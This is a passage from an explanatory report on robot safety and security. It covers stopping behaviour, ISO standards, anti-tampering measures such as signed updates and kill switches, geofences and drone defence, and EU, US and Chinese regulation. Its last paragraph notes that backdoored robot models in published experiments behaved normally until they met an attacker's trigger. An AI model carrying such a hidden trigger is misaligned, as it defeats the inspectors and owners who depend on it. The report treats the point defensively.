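The order is sensible, but makers would have to define "avoid people" carefully. Suppose a failing drone can come down only on a crowded street or on a fuel tank beside it. If the rule counts only the people the drone might hit, the drone will land on the tank, even though the fire could kill many more people than a crash in the street.

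A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman while pulling over. Pulling over would normally have been safer than staying where it had stopped, but its software had not recognised where she was.

Some robots have to move to reach a safe state, for example by pulling over, sitting down or landing. The main disadvantage is that these movements require working sensors and software, which may be what has failed. Anyone can cut a wire without knowing what is around the robot. In some cases a simple backup can help, such as a parachute that opens when a drone loses power.

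How a robot should stop also depends on what it is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that companies should decide in advance how an autonomous robot may end its work when someone withdraws its permission to continue. A robot carrying nothing can probably stop where it is, but one helping a patient out of bed must first lower the patient safely.

### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

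The rules for fixed industrial robots are well developed. ISO 10218 is the main international standard, and its first major revision since 2011 took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). ISO (2025) published the 223-page part on installing and using the robots in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part on the robots themselves now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the old edition.

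According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the revised standard also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and includes a way to test the maximum force of robots in the first class. It now covers robots that work alongside people, and cybersecurity where a weakness could affect safety. The United States has adopted the revision as its national standard, replacing one from 2012.

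None of this solves the problem of a robot that falls when its power fails. According to a proposal for a new standard, available from the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots does not cover factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, February 2026). In September a committee was still reviewing the draft, and ISO's member countries had not yet voted on it.

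Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes the work from the perspective of a participating supplier. The requirements must be clear enough to ensure safety without tying makers to technology that will soon be out of date. The experts therefore want to define how safe the result must be and let makers choose how to achieve it. This is reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but it makes good tests essential, because an inspector can't just check that a robot has a particular brake.

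The standard will also leave out many of the robots that people worry about. According to ISO's summary of the draft, it covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots, drones, road vehicles, robots that a person steers, and the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acid or molten metal. Household humanoids would fit better under ISO's standard for service robots, which has a new edition in final draft, awaiting approval.

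ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Franklin expects buyers and regulators to ask for certificates, which would put pressure on makers. But forecasters expect companies to ship at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026, well before the new standard is due. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

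Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by a humanoid. But many humanoids are still in laboratories and others work behind barriers, so this record is weak evidence that living with one would be safe.

### Safety settings that attackers can change

Sárosi also found that researchers had studied cybersecurity less often than physical safety. This gap is serious because an attacker who can change a robot's safety settings can remove its protection before anything goes wrong. In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive showed that they could remotely change the safety settings of robot arms designed to work beside people. That same year, attackers installed malicious software called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down. Those controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant,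 but the attackers could reach them through the network.

A small motor, or a metal block that keeps a joint from bending too far, has no settings for an attacker to change remotely. Makers should use such limits wherever the work allows. But a household robot that has to lift an adult needs motors strong enough to hurt a child, so the child's safety will depend on sensors and software that must be protected from tampering.

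## Protecting robots against tampering, hijacking and entry to dangerous places

Someone who opens up a robot can change that one robot. If he finds a password or key inside that also works on other robots, he can reach a whole fleet remotely. The most valuable protection against tampering is therefore to ensure that an attacker who takes one robot apart learns nothing useful about the others. In the formula N × f × h × T, this lowers N, the number of units that one flaw can reach.

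### Locks, seals and keys

Makers can lock the ports that their engineers use to load software, and cover the screws with a seal that tears when someone opens the case. The lock slows an intruder down. The seal only reveals tampering, which can shorten T if the owner notices the damage and takes the robot out of service. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that one person with ordinary tools could defeat most commercial seals within minutes.

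Robots are easiest to tamper with when they stand idle, so a delivery company can store and charge its robots in a guarded depot. This also lowers f, the fraction of robots that act together, because a hijacked robot behind a locked door can't join an attack. A guarded depot doesn't protect against an employee with a key, and household robots aren't kept in one.

Few known flaws require an attacker to touch the hardware. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 8 of the 1,134 assessed flaws in the flaw database linked to DEF CON do, while 897 can be used over a network or from nearby. Remote flaws may be overrepresented because researchers look harder for them, but most attackers will look harder for them too.

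Physical access still matters because an attacker can buy a robot and study it at leisure. The attack on Shark vacuums began this way. A security chip makes such attacks harder by storing a secret key that it never releases. When the maker's server sends a random number, the chip uses the key to compute a reply that only that robot could give. If every robot has a different key, someone who extracts one can impersonate only that robot.

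Giving each robot its own key protects it only if the server limits what each key can control and who can get it. Each Shark vacuum had its own digital certificate, but the permissions were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others. Unitree's online service would give a G1's secret key to any logged-in user, without checking who owned the robot. Stronger security on the robots themselves would not have helped in either case.

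### Software that has to prove where it came from

A digital signature lets a robot check who approved its software. The robot's maker computes the signature from the software and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The maker stores the public key in the robot's permanent memory at the factory. When the robot starts, a small permanent program checks the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the controller. If someone has changed a single character of the software, the check fails and the robot does not start.

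Signed start-up software lowers N, because an intruder can't permanently replace the controller, and it can shorten T, because a restart may remove the intruder. It doesn't prevent a jailbreak, which leaves the approved software unchanged. An attacker may also install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so the robot needs a counter that stops it from returning to older versions.

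A flaw in the permanent program is worse, since nobody can update that program. In 2018, researchers found one in the Nvidia chip of the Nintendo Switch games console, and consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. More recently, Anthropic's AI models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design whose developers have since fixed the flaw. Attackers can also use AI to look for such flaws.

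### Radio links and updates

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that mobile robots should receive no radio signals except over an encrypted channel reserved for an authorised human controller. They would exempt passengers' devices in a driverless car, as long as these stay separate from the car's own systems. This rule would have kept strangers out of the G1's Bluetooth link, and it lowers N. But it would also force makers to redesign every robot that relies on a server to plan its tasks, and attackers would concentrate on the remaining channel. The Vision 60 robot dog had its own Wi-Fi network, but anyone who joined it could open the control page without a password and trigger the emergency stop.

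Most makers will want to keep sending updates by radio, so they need to sign them. A signature shows that an update came from the maker, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who is already inside the company. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into the software of the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and about 18,000 customers installed the infected software. A maker can require two employees to approve each update separately, but both may approve code they don't understand.

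Staged updates limit the damage from mistakes. The maker first sends an update to 1 percent of its robots, waits a day, sends it to 10 percent, waits again and then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, the update would have crashed 85,000. Staging protects less against an attacker, who can write an update that behaves normally until every robot has it. Staging also delays urgent fixes.

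### Updating by cable

Vermeer and colleagues would go further and allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. Nobody could then change the software by radio or during a task. They expect the rule to help with urgent repairs too, because every robot has to return to charge.

Delivering software updates through the charging cable could slow an attacker, depending on how the updates reach the charging station. If the station is online, a humanoid with a two-hour battery could receive a repair within hours, but an attacker who took over the server behind 68,000 stations would reach 68,000 robots almost as quickly. Defenders would gain a few hours and would still depend on the update's signature.

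If the stations are offline, nobody can hijack the fleet remotely through its updates, but someone has to take each software fix to every robot in person. A hundred technicians, each visiting eight homes a day, would need 85 working days, or about four months, to reach 68,000 homes. During that time, attackers could compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then use it on robots still waiting for a visit.

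One compromise is to let radio messages take abilities away but never add any. The maker could send a short signed message that switches off Bluetooth or halves the top speed of every robot at once, then deliver the new software by cable later. An attacker who forged such a message could make the robots less useful but couldn't make them attack anyone. The maker can also repair some flaws on its own servers, as Unitree and SharkNinja did, without touching the robots. Offline updates make most sense in a warehouse or military base, where all the robots are in one place and staff are on hand. In private homes, leaving a known flaw unfixed for four months is probably more dangerous than allowing updates by radio.

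### Ten fleets instead of one

A company can also divide its robots into fleets, each with its own keys, update server and administrators. In the earlier example of 68,000 humanoids under one flawed controller, the harm in the first hour was $340 million, or 340 serious injuries. With ten fleets of 6,800, someone who broke into one server could cause a tenth of that, or $34 million.

Splitting one fleet into ten, each with its own server, leaves the average harm unchanged. Suppose each server has a 1 percent chance of a break-in every year. With a single fleet, the expected harm is 0.01 × $340 million = $3.4 million a year. With ten, it is 10 × 0.01 × $34 million, which is also $3.4 million. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent, but the worst case becomes extremely unlikely if the break-ins are independent. A city's hospitals can also cope much better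 with 34 serious injuries in an hour than with 340.

Real break-ins would not be fully independent. Ten fleets that run the same controller share its flaws, and if one administrator uses the same password for all of them, an attacker who learns it can get into every fleet. Using different software for each fleet would avoid the shared flaws, but the company would have to write and check ten programs, and might do it badly.

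### A switch that stops every robot

Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to carry a receiver that can trigger a safe shutdown. Remote shutdown has worked on farm machinery. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of it from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. By the time some of it reached Chechnya, the dealer had locked it remotely, and the thieves could not start it.

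The switch shortens T. In the worst robotaxi case considered earlier, 500 hijacked cars cause $1.25 billion of harm in 15 minutes. If the operator could stop them all after one minute, the harm would be 500 cars × $10 million per car per hour × 1/60 hour, or about $83 million.

An attacker can use the switch too. In August 2023, somebody stopped more than 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal. The signal was three tones on an open radio frequency, and anyone with cheap equipment could send it. Nobody was hurt, because a train that brakes on its track is usually safe.

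Robotaxis are similar enough to trains that the switch looks worthwhile. At the earlier assumption of $50 per car per hour, a false alarm that stops 1,000 taxis for two hours costs $100,000. Stopping the hijack after one minute instead of 15 saves almost $1.17 billion, enough to pay for more than 11,000 false alarms. This calculation assumes that the hijack happens, and it leaves out harms such as delaying an ambulance stuck behind the stopped cars. For a drone in flight or a robot lifting a patient, a false alarm can injure someone, so the signal should trigger a controlled stop.

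The receiver should bypass the controller, as a good emergency stop does. It should accept only signed messages, and each message should expire within minutes so that nobody can record one and replay it a month later. An attacker can still jam the signal. The maker could instead build robots that run only while they keep receiving permission, but then anyone with a jammer could stop them. The maker has to choose which failure its customers can better tolerate.

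### Maps, keep-out signals and DJI's change of mind

A fence or a row of steel posts lowers h regardless of what software a robot is running. At a fuel depot, though, it would not stop drones or the robots that work inside.

A geofence is much cheaper. It is a boundary, set by software or radio, that a robot is built not to cross. Usually the robot compares its satellite position with a map. Vermeer and colleagues propose instead that refineries and similar sites broadcast a keep-out signal that every mobile robot must obey, so nobody needs an up-to-date map.

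Keep-out maps and keep-out signals work only if the robot's controller is programmed to follow them. A hijacker can delete the map or make the robot ignore the signal, and a home-made drone may never have had either. Feng and colleagues warn that false satellite signals can make a robot miscalculate its position, which would let an attacker steer it across a boundary without its controller detecting the crossing. A fake keep-out transmitter could clear delivery robots off a street. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest using keep-out signals to direct faulty robots to a safe place, but a thief could fake such a signal to steal the robots.

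The best-known geofence belonged to DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones. For about a decade, its drones would not enter certain areas around airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot got permission through DJI. In January 2025, DJI replaced these barriers in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, after making a similar change in much of Europe. It argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly and that the authorities should enforce the law. DJI was free to remove the barriers because American law had never required them.

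Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit an aircraft that was fighting the wildfires in Los Angeles. It made a hole in the wing and put the aircraft out of service for several days. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. His lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. DJI's barriers were still in use at the time, so the accident shows that they didn't stop every flight they were meant to stop, though it doesn't show how many others they had prevented.

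A government that wants a geofence to last has to require it by law. When the United States barred new models of foreign drones in December 2025, it did not require changes to the drones already on sale, which warn about restricted areas but do not block entry.

Since 2024 the American authorities have relied more on beacons. Most drones in the United States must broadcast an identity, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Vermeer and colleagues want robots on the ground to broadcast their location and condition too, so that people nearby can check that an approaching robot is harmless. A beacon shortens T because it lets the police find a careless pilot quickly, but a hostile pilot can switch it off or broadcast a false identity.

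### Fifty seconds to stop a drone

Sites that cannot rely on geofences need to detect drones themselves. Radar can confuse a small drone with a bird, and a radio receiver cannot detect a drone that isn't transmitting. Even a sensor that detects a drone a kilometre away leaves little time to respond, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 50 seconds. If a guard needs 30 seconds to make sure that it isn't a bird or a hobbyist's stray drone, 20 seconds are left to stop it.

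Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but an autonomous drone may not need a pilot, and both sides in Ukraine use drones that avoid jamming by receiving commands through a long optical fibre. Nets, interceptor drones and guns work on these too, but the falling wreckage can cause damage below. When drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours in September 2025, the police decided not to shoot them down because of the passengers, aircraft and fuel depots underneath. In most countries, the owner of a private site is not allowed to jam or shoot at a drone, and the police will rarely arrive within 50 seconds. A steel frame or net over the tanks works without anyone having to decide to act, and some Russian refineries have put them up.

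### Leaving out the processor

Vermeer and colleagues' rule that makers should add only the hardware a task requires lowers h permanently, because an attacker cannot hijack hardware that a robot does not have. They apply the rule to on-board computers too. If a robot's processor is too small to run a very capable AI model, the robot is less useful to an attacker who has such a model. They also suggest keeping artificial general intelligence out of robot controllers, and forbidding it to write or install a controller unless a person approves. A narrower program would steer the robot, although a more general model might have helped to produce it.

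A small processor protects a robot only if its radio links are also restricted, because an attacker can otherwise run the large model elsewhere and send the robot commands by radio. A maker that saves money on processors will be tempted to move the planning to a server, which makes the robot depend on such a link. A narrow program on board avoids both problems, but may not manage the varied jobs for which people buy humanoids.

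Vermeer and colleagues admit that such bans are hard to enforce. Hostile builders will ignore them, honest companies may design around the wording, and there will be too many robots to inspect. They would therefore vary the rules by place. For example, they would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices but keep even that out of a military command centre.

### What European law requires

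The European Union is bringing in two laws that will make some of these measures mandatory. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the first covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity as well as moving parts, and replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027. Makers will have to design robots so that connecting another device cannot create a danger, protect safety software against tampering, and ensure that the robot records interventions in that software.

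The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the technical standard for protection against tampering was running late, and that industry representatives wanted the cybersecurity clauses postponed to December 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but a later Northern Ireland Assembly document still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment also exempts makers of machines with AI safety components from complying separately with most of the EU's AI Act.

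The second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to almost any product that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* adds that a final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available, and that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

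These duties apply to robots already on the market, but only when criminals are using a flaw. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that makers generally need not report a flaw that an honest researcher has found. There is no public evidence that anyone abused the Shark flaw, so it would not have triggered the 24-hour reporting deadline, and SharkNinja could still have taken months to repair it.

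That changes on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess risks, build in security and supply updates for as long as they support a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that products sold before then are exempt from these wider duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Most makers will be able to certify their own products, but Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* says that the standards they need to do so are not ready.

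### What American law requires

The United States has concentrated on where robots are made. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval nearly all electronic devices need before they go on sale, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it is barred from approving. It added foreign-made drones and their main parts in December 2025 and foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July 2026.

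According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the definition of advanced robotic devices covers connected robots that move on the ground, sense their surroundings and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with their docking station. That includes humanoids and robot dogs, and probably many vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Fixed industrial arms, medical robots and connected cars are exempt, and a 230-gram talking toy is too light. Regardless of the maker's nationality, a robot counts as American only if it comes from a US factory and, unless it is an ordinary off-the-shelf product, more than 65 percent of its component costs are domestic.

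A maker of foreign robots can apply for an exemption from the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. It must disclose its owners, the origin of every component and who is responsible for software updates, and submit a dated plan to manufacture in the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The first two exemptions for robots went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward*. More exemptions followed in November, according to *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026).

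The ban does not apply to the robots most likely to cause trouble soon. The FCC (2026) says people may keep the robots they own, shops may keep selling models it has already approved, and the rule does not restrict what federal agencies buy. N therefore falls only as old models wear out or go off sale.

The ban also nearly blocked security repairs. Under a rule from 2025, makers may not change a product once it is on the list, even to patch a flaw. Makers could not patch foreign drones for a month, until the FCC made an exception. The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) made the same exception for robots on the day the FCC listed them, and allows updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the exception then lapses, robots still in use could have known flaws that makers are not allowed to fix.

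On 28 October 2026, President Trump proclaimed that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The proclamation imposes no tariffs yet, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Officials have until about 26 April 2027 to report on negotiations with other countries.

### What Chinese law requires

China's newest rules restrict robot exports but do not make robots harder to hijack. From 29 December 2026, companies will need a state licence to sell certain robots abroad, including walking and wheeled ones that weigh more than 65 kilograms without a battery, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*. The rules also cover powered joints and the software for walking robots.

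Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report any flaw they learn of to the industry ministry within two days. Unlike the European rule, this covers flaws that nobody has yet used in an attack. The ministry therefore learns about many flaws before anyone has repaired them, which helps it organise defences but could also help Chinese intelligence agencies carry out attacks.

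### Shutting out foreign suppliers

The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) includes a government finding that hostile actors could spy on Americans using data from foreign-produced robots, or "remotely commandeer the robots". The best reason to take this seriously is that nearly all the measures above depend on the maker being honest. Signed updates, for example, offer no protection if the company that signs them is hostile, or if its government can force it to cooperate, as Chinese intelligence law allows. In 2025, researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Unitree said hackers had obtained the key to another company's service.

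The policy's weakness is that it uses place of manufacture as a stand-in for security, so an American-made lawnmower with the same password in every unit would not need an exemption. The Vision 60, with its open control page, comes from Ghost Robotics in Philadelphia, and SharkNinja has its headquarters in Massachusetts. The documents that Morgan Lewis lists for an exemption describe owners, suppliers and factories, but include no test of whether a stranger can take over the robot.

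Reuters' *Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026) reports that officials wanted both to counter security threats and to bring industries back to the United States. A domestic supply of robots would be valuable in a war, but that is a different benefit from making robots hard to hijack.

Replacing Chinese robots and parts would be expensive. According to UA.News, Morgan Stanley estimated that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. Both figures are far above the estimated cost of a whole G1, presumably because they are for a larger and stronger robot. 24tv.ua's *Китай вводить нові експортні правила, які вплинуть на технологічну галузь США* quotes Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor in Illinois, who thinks replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much. Intel needed a one-year waiver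 to modify the foreign-made transport robots in its chip factories. It said it could not obtain such robots in the United States, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Higher prices would lower N by slowing the spread of robots, but a market with fewer makers may leave more robots exposed to each flaw.

Critics also doubt the evidence. Tao, Chi and Ma (2026), in *China vows to protect firms after US robot, inverter import bans*, call the ban self-defeating, which is to be expected from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* says it has seen no evidence of a security risk from DJI. That publication has less reason to defend China, though its readers want to buy the drones. In August 2026 an American appeals court found that the Pentagon had given no public reason for one of its claims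 about DJI, that the company contributes to China's defence industry. But Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, report that the court faulted the lower court for looking only at the unclassified record, so the reason may be in secret documents. The case concerns a separate Pentagon list, and the FCC's ban on foreign drones does not depend on it.

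A less expensive alternative would be to let foreign companies sell robots if an independent firm in the buyer's country held the signing keys and inspected every update. This would address the danger of a hostile maker more directly than rules about where a robot's parts come from. Inspectors would find it hard to detect backdoors, though, because the backdoored robot models in published experiments behaved normally until they met the attacker's signal.
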